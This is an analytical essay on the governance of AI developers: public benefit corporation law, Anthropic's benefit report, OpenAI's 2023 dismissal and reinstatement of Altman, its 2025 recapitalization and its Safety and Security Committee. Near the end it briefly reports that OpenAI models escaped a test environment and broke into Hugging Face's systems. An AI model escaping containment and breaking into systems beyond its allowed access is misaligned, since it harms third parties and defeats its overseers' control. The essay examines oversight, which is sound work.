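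The shareholders had conceded that the committee members had no conflict of interest and had not been grossly negligent. The remaining question was whether "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would have approved the deal. Cook treated this as the existing test for corporate waste, which a decision fails only if the company gets essentially nothing in return. MPower had received money it badly needed.

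The shareholders also argued that the committee had done no balancing, since the record showed none. Cook replied that they could have used their legal right to inspect the company's books and records before suing, but had not. They had to present facts suggesting a failure to balance, and their complaint was only about the search for a better deal. Directors therefore need not explain to a court how they weighed the three interests until a challenger produces some evidence that they failed to do so.

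*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026) concludes that an informed, disinterested board with a rational purpose should have wide flexibility. This seems right, although a single trial court decision does not settle the question. The plaintiffs were shareholders who wanted better financial terms, and nobody accused MPower of neglecting its students. A claim that a PBC had neglected its mission would be a different case, and the shareholders bringing it might have inspected the company's records first.

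### Many decisions permitted, few compelled

In the worked example, a developer could earn 100 from a release that would cause 50 of harm. If its directors have no conflicts of interest and study the test results, the safe harbor protects them whether they release the model or hold it back. CNA reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its board may not resolve conflicts in favour of shareholders. That warning did not commit the board to resolving them in favour of anyone else.

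The law professor Ann Lipton told NDTV that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form is a declaration to the public without "any real enforcement power behind it", and that shareholders decide in practice how closely a company keeps to its mission. McDonnell and Rozenshtein predicted that benefit status would be a "fig leaf" if OpenAI gave up nonprofit control, which it ultimately did not. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that PBC status allows directors to balance public interests against profit but does not make them accountable to other stakeholders or align their incentives with the public's. Anthropic created the trust to fill that gap.

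Defenders of the form can reply that permission matters when the law would otherwise discourage a costly choice. The business judgment rule gives directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation plenty of room to delay releasing a dangerous model, but the delay must ultimately serve shareholders, as Cook restates in his opinion. A PBC's directors can openly say that they delayed the release because the model might hurt people outside the company. Their lawyers have less reason to discourage them from saying so, and outsiders are more likely to hear the real reason.

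Kelly (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?*, calls the public benefit corporation a firm step away from maximising investors' gains, and distinguishes companies that make a profit from those that maximise it. But she considers the form incomplete unless people committed to the mission also hold a majority of board seats.

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may weigh the public benefit against shareholders' returns. This permission changes a forecast only where ordinary corporate law would have stopped a board from being cautious. That is probably rare for decisions about releasing a model, since the business judgment rule already protects most delays. The permission matters more when a company is for sale. An ordinary corporation selling control would have to seek the best price for its shareholders, whereas a PBC could accept less from a buyer with stronger safety practices.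 A forecaster should therefore consider a PBC somewhat more likely to make a costly safety choice, but the form also makes more outcomes lawful and so harder to rule out.

Anthropic made one such optional choice in October 2026. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to a new fund that might give to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out because of AI. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The commitment needed shareholders' approval, and Anthropic keeps control of the money because it set up the fund as a wholly owned company. The board would also have complied with the PBC statute if it had kept the shares.

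A public benefit corporation's charter can require directors to do something that the statute only permits. OpenAI Group PBC's charter, for example, requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. If the directors comply, they will not weigh profit in those decisions.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Report

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Associated Press in May 2026 that benefit status helps investors, employees and outsiders understand the company's intentions and "hold us accountable to them" (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*). Anthropic tries to explain those intentions mainly in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company made the report public and promises a new one every year, which is more than the statute requires.

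The report measures progress towards five goals, which Anthropic calls pillars:

- The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
- AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law.
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- AI's benefits are shared by everyone.

These goals are more specific than "the long term benefit of humanity", but most describe the state of the world rather than the company's conduct. If governments fail to pass safety laws, Anthropic may have lobbied badly, or it may have had no chance of succeeding. Amodei acknowledges in the foreword that the company controls some outcomes directly and needs partners for the rest.

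The goals can also conflict, and listing them does not settle which should take priority. On the web page for its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic explains that the third pillar includes democracies holding the lead in AI. That could be a reason to release a powerful model quickly, while unsolved safety problems could be a reason to wait.

Amodei's foreword gives some concrete evidence of benefit. Security teams used Claude, Anthropic's model, to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an aid group's team used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is investigating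 why.

Outsiders could check some of these claims with the organisations involved. But in all three cases, doing good also increased use of Anthropic's product, so they are weak evidence of what the company would do if safety cost it a lot of revenue. Later reports may be more useful, because readers will see which goals Anthropic has kept, dropped or reworded.

Anthropic judged its own progress in five chapters under the heading "Our assessment", which are followed by a two-page commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The commentary adds the view of people who could use their power to elect directors if they thought the assessment was wrong. But it is no substitute for an audit, because the trustees helped choose the board that runs the company. Their praise is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is keeping to its mission, though criticism from them in the company's own report would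 be strong evidence that it is not.

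## Control by a nonprofit board: OpenAI from 2015 to the dismissal of its chief executive

OpenAI's structure was stricter before its operating company became a public benefit corporation. The for-profit company had a contractual duty to put the mission first, and a nonprofit's board decided what the mission required. In November 2023 that board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which surprised even the company's largest investor. Altman got his job back five days later, a reversal that would have surprised anyone who judged the board's power only by its legal authority.

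### A charity that took investors' money

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk as its main early funder, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk left the board in February 2018. By March 2019 the remaining leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they expected to raise in donations, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. They therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes.

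They called it a "capped-profit" company. Each investor could earn up to an agreed multiple of their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the multiple at 100 for the first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. In an example from TechCrunch, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap after earning $1 billion. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million.

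Well below the cap, these investors had the same reasons to want profit as any others, so the cap could change their preferences only when they stood to make enormous gains. Suppose the company can choose between a cautious plan that is sure to earn $1 billion on this stake and a risky plan with an even chance of earning $3 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the risky plan is worth $1.5 billion on average to the investor, who might well prefer it. With the $1 billion cap, it is worth only $500 million, and the investor would choose the cautious plan. But the nonprofit would get nothing from the cautious plan and $1 billion on average from the risky one. The cap thus gave the nonprofit, rather than the investors, a financial reason to gamble, and the design relied on the directors to resist it.

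Outsiders knew the first cap but not most of the later ones. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps and that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that July, was not part of the first round. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* says that OpenAI negotiated these caps investor by investor, and cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was by then in single digits. Without knowing each cap, outsiders could not work out how a given profit would be split between investors and the nonprofit.

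In the subsidiary's operating agreement, its contract with investors, OpenAI warned that they might lose all their money and that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. It said it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI also displayed the warning on its website, as heise online's *Investments are donations* reports. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he had not considered Microsoft's investments donations and that the partnership had a clear commercial side from the start, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*.

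### What the board could do on paper

Investors and employees agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the company at any one time. Those who did could not vote on questions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as when to pay investors. In Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, the law professor Jill Horwitz said that OpenAI had "very carefully structured" these arrangements to protect the nonprofit's ultimate control.

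The board could also dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Hardly anyone except a state attorney general could challenge the directors afterwards, and the published structure did not require them to explain a decision to investors, staff or the public.

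The mission ruled out very little. Under its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI could fulfil its mission of benefiting humanity by helping others build artificial general intelligence. In 2019 OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got nothing. Directors could therefore defend expanding the company, merging it or perhaps letting it fail.

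The board's membership mattered more than usual because so few people shared so much power. The board had eight members in March 2019. By November 2023, Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky and Shivon Zilis had left and Helen Toner, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had joined, leaving six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at OpenAI. The other three members, who did not work there, were Toner, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo and entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. These three outsiders could form a majority against Altman only if Brockman or Sutskever joined them.

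### The dismissal and the return

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, as Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026).

The public learned of the dismissal on Friday, when the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but gave no example (OpenAI, 2023). The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same day, and three more people left, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

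Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and Nadella had appeared on stage with Altman at an OpenAI event about two weeks before the dismissal. The directors gave key stakeholders no advance notice. Nadella testified that he was "pretty surprised" and thought the board could have told an investor and close partner which incidents led to its decision. GeekWire reports that he never got an explanation beyond the public one.

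Over the weekend OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that allowing this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's later testimony, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but did not think it was true then. He and Toner thus disagreed about what the mission required within days of voting together to dismiss Altman. Directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but the talks soon collapsed. Sutskever said the other directors supported the idea, which Marketing AI Institute reports Toner has publicly denied.

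On Sunday the directors issued a second statement, insisting that the dismissal was the only way to defend the mission. Murati refused to sign it. That night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Directionally very bad."

On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI research team there, and Nadella offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. Employees signed an open letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. Field counts more than 750 signatures. iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives more than 700 out of about 770 employees, so at least nine in ten signed. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, depriving the board of its fourth vote, and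 wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Fortune, 2023).

Even Shear, the new chief executive, could not get a full account of why the board had removed Altman. He wrote on Monday that it was not over any specific disagreement about safety, but he also threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

By Tuesday Altman was discussing a new board with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives in a text thread that became evidence in 2026. He proposed D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Microsoft's president thought Summers was too risky. Altman was also unenthusiastic, but he wanted to save the company and asked whether the others could accept the choice. Nadella also objected to two candidates because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors.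 He pointed out in court that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

The board agreed to rehire Altman that day. By Wednesday he was chief executive again, though he had no board seat and faced an internal investigation (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*). Of the four directors who had dismissed him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined him on the board.

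### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but did not release the full report, according to O'Brien and Hadero.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. The directors had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The firm also criticised them for acting hastily, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that they had believed the dismissal would ease internal management problems and had not expected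 it to destabilise the company.

The firm found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The same directors could therefore have lawfully kept him on the same evidence.

The new directors decided what to publish, and they had reason to want a finding that supported the reinstatement because they owed their seats to the same settlement. Zilis, the former director, testified in 2026 that the investigators had not told the public what really happened. She was not neutral either, since she is close to Musk, whose lawyers had called her as a witness. Still, the summary did more than vindicate Altman, since it included both criticism of the old board and an acknowledgement that the old board's statement was accurate.

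After the review, Altman rejoined the board with three new directors. One of them was Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested in the text thread. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a board committee on its mission and strategy.

### What the trial revealed

Toner had given part of her account on a podcast in 2024, but most of the detail came out at the trial in spring 2026. She testified that the directors dismissed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to their oversight, not over any single act. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), she learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and was not surprised because she was used to the board knowing little. Zilis said the whole board was extremely concerned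 about the launch. McCauley recalled repeated crises and real doubts about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them.

Much of the evidence had come from Murati, who passed screenshots and allegations to Sutskever. He compiled them in a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year but had thought Altman's removal impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing message, because he expected Altman to put an end to their discussions if he found out.

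Sutskever admitted relying on Murati's word for parts of the memo without checking it. One part concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go through OpenAI's internal safety review. He still did not know in October 2025 whether it had. Murati testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review, and that she did not think he was telling the truth (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

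This testimony is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal, because directors can object to a false statement about a safety review without believing that the model is dangerous. Schizer, assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Safety seems to have mattered to the directors mainly because they could not supervise it if the chief executive misinformed them.

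Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The suit was about OpenAI's duty to its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

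### What outsiders could not have known

Before 17 November an outsider could have learned from public documents that the board was able to dismiss Altman and that investors could not prevent it. Several facts that made the dismissal likely were secret:

- Sutskever wanted Altman gone and had put his case in writing.
- Murati, who publicly supported Altman's return, had supplied much of the evidence against him.
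- The directors believed that Altman was keeping information from them, including about ChatGPT.
- Four directors had signed the dismissal a day before anyone announced it.

A forecaster could have seen from the published list of directors that a single executive's vote could decide the outcome. To predict that vote, the forecaster would have needed to know what Sutskever thought of Altman, which Sutskever was taking care to hide. On 15 November, a sensible estimate of the probability that Altman would lose his job within the week would have been close to zero.

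The reversal was also hard to foresee because the employees had not yet decided what they would do, so no document could have recorded it. Even the four directors, who had far more information than any outsider, failed to predict the revolt. After the first departures and Microsoft's offer, though, an outsider could have made a fairly good forecast from public information. By Monday, most of the staff were publicly threatening to leave, and Microsoft had enough computing power and was ready to employ them.

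### How the board lost with all its legal powers intact

The directors could act suddenly because they needed nobody's consent. In an ordinary company, a board planning to remove a successful chief executive would usually first consult the largest shareholders, who could replace the directors at the next election. OpenAI's directors did not face election by shareholders, so they could keep their plan secret until the decision was final, and outsiders got no warning from leaks or negotiations.

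Because the mission was so open to interpretation, the directors could also justify dismissing Altman without showing that it would achieve anything in particular. Their statement that he was "not consistently candid" was a reason to distrust him, but it gave employees no way to judge whether humanity would be better off without him. The employees appealed to the mission too, writing in their letter that the directors had undermined it. Only the board, which the employees no longer trusted, had the authority to settle the disagreement.

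The directors had no legal duty to explain the dismissal, and because they stayed silent, others supplied the explanation. McCauley testified that she heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees and calling the dismissal an evil coup. Murati could have told the staff that her own complaints had contributed to it, but did not. Toner said in her deposition that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would influence the outcome.

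Finally, the board controlled OpenAI but not the researchers and computing power that made it valuable. The researchers could resign, and Microsoft supplied much of the computing power and had contract rights of its own. If nearly everyone had left for Microsoft, the directors would still have governed OpenAI, but with few people to do the work. Their legal authority never changed during the five days, but they gave in because it had become almost useless.

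### Two readings

On one reading, the structure worked until Microsoft and the employees forced the board to back down. OpenAI had built a board that could resist investors, which was part of the reason McCauley joined it. When the board concluded that the chief executive was misleading it, it removed him despite the money at stake. A board elected by investors might not have done so. The written findings fit this account well, since even the review commissioned by the new board found that the old board had told the truth about its reasons and acted within its powers.

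The opposing reading is that a board answerable to nobody behaved unpredictably. Murati, who shared some of the directors' complaints, testified that they had not followed a process that people could trust, according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. She thought their handling of the dismissal had caused "complete and utter chaos". Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience. Nadella called it "amateur city". Nadella had an investment to protect, and Murati and Sutskever had their reputations to protect after changing sides, but WilmerHale reached much the same view of the process.

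The readings differ most on whether a fuller explanation would have allowed the decision to stand. If the directors had on the first day described the memo, the ChatGPT launch and the dispute over the safety review, some employees might have hesitated to sign. But most might have signed anyway, because they admired Altman or feared for the company. Murati texted Altman on the Sunday night that the directors did not care if everyone quit. If she was right, they were prepared for the first threat but gave way later, perhaps because Sutskever changed his mind.

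The evidence suggests that the second reading better explains the timing and manner of the dismissal, but poor judgment was only part of the cause. Directors who depend on a chief executive for information, and think that he manipulates them, have a good reason not to warn him. The board kept its decision secret, which made it unpredictable, as much because the board was weak inside the company as because it was free from outside control. The first reading better explains the reversal, since Altman returned even though no one had shown that the board's complaint was false.

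Predictions about OpenAI after 2023 depend on which of these explanations is right. If inexperience was the main problem, a more seasoned board with the same powers might still dismiss a chief executive, but after a proper inquiry and with a public explanation. If the staff and Microsoft held the real power, later directors would avoid any conflict they expected to lose. The magazine article *Non-profit motives* observed at the time that the new directors were likely to be closer to investors but would keep "the same unchecked powers". OpenAI states that the nonprofit kept its power to choose the company's directors after the October 2025 restructuring. Since 2023, the rules have therefore been a better guide to the board's powers than to its willingness to use them.

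## OpenAI since 2025: a foundation, a public benefit corporation and two attorneys general

On 27 December 2024, thirteen months after Altman returned, OpenAI's leaders proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Under their plan, a new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. During the next ten months, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit still had the right to appoint all of the company's directors.

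### The plan of December 2024

The plan was hard to predict from OpenAI's public promises. In written testimony to the US Senate in 2023, quoted in Not For Private Gain, Altman said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The December announcement mentioned neither that promise nor the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI also did not commit to writing its mission into the new company's charter.

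News reports gave outsiders earlier notice of OpenAI's planned conversion than the company did. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 because of news that OpenAI planned to convert. The company announced its plan eleven weeks later.

An outsider could also have worked out who might stop OpenAI's restructuring. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had powers because OpenAI holds charitable assets in the state. Forecasting what the two would decide was much harder, since they relied on information from OpenAI and negotiated with the company in private.

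Campaigners tried to influence the attorneys general. In an open letter in April 2025, Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI's founding documents commit it to making AGI benefit humanity and not to "the private gain of any person", so its directors would breach their duty if they gave up control. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations separately petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. OpenAI sent it on 15 May, ten days after dropping the part of the plan that most worried its critics.

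### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office says that this followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), similarly writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company made several changes as a result of the whole negotiation. The attorneys general therefore probably deserve much of the credit, but outsiders cannot tell how far the petitions influenced them.

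There had been one public clue in February 2025. Not For Private Gain notes that the *Financial Times* reported then that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Those rights would also protect OpenAI's directors from its largest shareholders. A forecaster in the spring of 2025 therefore had reason to expect the nonprofit to keep choosing the directors, both because the attorneys general might insist on it and because OpenAI's leaders might find it useful. That forecast would have been right, but it would not have shown whether OpenAI cared more about its mission, its regulators or its independence from Musk.

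The announcement also left "control" undefined. On 12 May Not For Private Gain warned that directors of the new company would lose the existing duty to put the mission first unless the company's charter preserved that duty. From May onwards, outsiders could be fairly confident that the nonprofit would appoint the board, but they could not know how much weight the board would have to give to the mission, because OpenAI and the attorneys general were still negotiating that.

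### What the Foundation holds

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed its recapitalization, a reorganisation of who owns which shares and rights. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Taylor valued the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The nonprofit had reportedly owned about 2% before the change. As part of the recapitalization, the nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the investors' caps.

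In its place the Foundation received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The price would have to grow by about 17% a year on average. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot compare it with what the Foundation gave up. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

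The Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI's directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which only the Foundation holds. It would have the same right if it owned 5% of the company instead of 26%. Fortune (2026) reported that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control", but that percentage describes ownership rather than control. The article also quoted the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim's view that OpenAI now ranks its profits above the safety of its products, and he may be right about that.

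Ownership matters more when shareholders want to remove a director. The Foundation can dismiss a company director by a vote of its own board. Shareholders can also remove one with a two-thirds majority, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares must vote for it. With a 20% stake, the figure would be about 83%. Even if the other shareholders won, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

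The Foundation's board can also give up control of the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors only while it holds its Class N shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to relinquish them.

### The terms that the attorneys general obtained

Bonta's office and OpenAI agreed to the memorandum on 27 October 2025. The next day, Jennings stated that she did not object to the recapitalization, after securing largely the same commitments. The table lists the terms that matter most for predicting OpenAI's decisions and the most direct way to enforce each one.

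| Term | What OpenAI must do | How someone could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-only safety decisions | On safety and security issues, company directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The Foundation can replace the directors; California can take OpenAI to court |
| Power to stop a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow its release | The Foundation can rely on its contract with the company; the attorneys general can act against Foundation directors who neglect their duty |
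| Approval of major changes | The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote for directors | The Foundation can refuse consent |
| Notice | The Foundation must tell California's attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new company mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights | The attorney general can demand missing information and go to court before the change takes effect |
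| Meetings | Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | The attorney general can ask a court to order the meetings |
| Public report | The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | Anyone can see whether a report has appeared; California can sue if it has not |
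| Foundation-only directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors must have no seat on the company's board | Anyone can compare the two lists of directors; either attorney general can insist on the change |

Disputes over California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The memorandum sets no fines, so a judge would have to decide how OpenAI should remedy a breach. Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to it, so a customer or campaign group that notices a breach can complain to Bonta's office but probably can't sue under the agreement.

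Bonta also kept the option of challenging the recapitalization later. He agreed not to object provided that OpenAI had given him accurate information and omitted nothing material, and he reserved all his other rights. Jennings can go to court on behalf of OpenAI's beneficiaries, and told the *Financial Times* that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

The 21-day rule gives the attorney general time to review but no automatic veto. Bonta's office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense during that period, and the notice does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts. OpenAI does not have to tell the public, so an investor or customer might learn of a change of control only after the attorney general had spent three weeks examining it. The meetings also help the two offices more than anyone else. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), nothing about their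 timing or content is public.

The mission-only rule is the hardest of these terms to enforce because it concerns directors' reasons. A board could approve a release to win customers and record only the release's benefits to humanity. Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to require the committee to write a record at the time of each important safety decision. Without these records, an investigator would have to reconstruct the directors' motives months later.

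Directors who follow the rule may not be cautious. In the worked example, the rule stops directors from considering the developer's profit, but they can still count a model's benefits to humanity as a reason to release it. Two boards that apply the rule honestly could therefore disagree about releasing a model that might speed up medical research and also help attackers break into computers.

Outsiders also don't know which decisions count as "safety and security" issues. The memorandum includes everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but the committee's exact powers depend on a board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the company, both unpublished. Releasing a dangerous model is clearly a safety decision, but lobbying against a safety law or signing a contract with the Pentagon may not be. If directors classify the Pentagon contract as ordinary business, they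 may consider the revenue from it, so a forecaster needs to know the classification before applying the rule.

### The same people on both boards

When the recapitalization took effect, every director of the company also sat on the Foundation's board. The only Foundation director not on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Critics say that this overlap makes the Foundation's control an illusion. Before the deal, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen had made a similar complaint in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, arguing that the whole enterprise had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023 and that the nonprofit's control was a formality.

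Not For Private Gain explains how the overlap between the two boards could undo the Foundation's powers. The right to dismiss company directors is powerful if the people who hold it are loyal only to the mission. But when those people are also the company's directors, they would have to dismiss themselves. If they are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's rights mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

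In reply, OpenAI mainly cites its legal rules. Taylor wrote in 2025 that the nonprofit "remains in control" and that OpenAI had the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. OpenAI also describes every Foundation director except Altman as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, though the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it. A defender could add that shared directors know more about the business than a separate board would. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that he kept them poorly informed.

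OpenAI has changed its boards twice since the summer of 2026. In July it added the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). Not For Private Gain points out that both men run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, profiled on OpenAI's website. The company's board may still count them as independent, because the memorandum lets it decide whether a relationship could compromise a director.

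The other change was the appointment of Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September. Christiano is a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems working in people's interests. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also join the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on that board. The difference mattered because OpenAI had until late October to find another director who served only the Foundation.

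An outsider could have predicted that OpenAI would appoint someone to such a seat by the deadline, because the agreement required it. The agreement did not require a safety expert, so the choice of Christiano is better evidence of how seriously the Foundation takes its safety role. Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation-only directors, still do not control the Foundation's board. If all eleven directors vote, they need at least four colleagues who also sit on the company's board to reach a majority of six. They have more influence on the committee. According to Inside Philanthropy, its members also include Adam D'Angelo, who serves on both boards.

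### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the Foundation's control is real is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

These delays show that the committee does more than approve whatever the company sends it. But outsiders cannot estimate how likely a delay is from two requests without knowing how many models the committee reviewed. A delay would be a serious possibility for any release if the committee had reviewed five models, but unusual if it had reviewed fifty. OpenAI also has not disclosed how long the delays lasted or how much they cost. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has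 asked only for delays that mattered little to the company.

The committee also depends on other people to tell it about problems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". They repaired a server that the models had crashed and resumed similar tests on 7 July. Not For Private Gain does not establish whether anyone told the committee about these events before the attack. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

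Under the memorandum, Kolter receives all the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety. This does not help if staff have not told either board about a problem. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark does not prove that he thinks the Foundation has no oversight role. Still, a forecaster should expect the committee to have more influence over planned releases, which it reviews, than over decisions engineers make during testing.

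OpenAI could have answered some of these questions in its first public report, but it had not published one by September 2026, when the first year was not yet over. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee had used its powers, what staff the committee had and what the company had told it about the attack.

### Musk v. OpenAI

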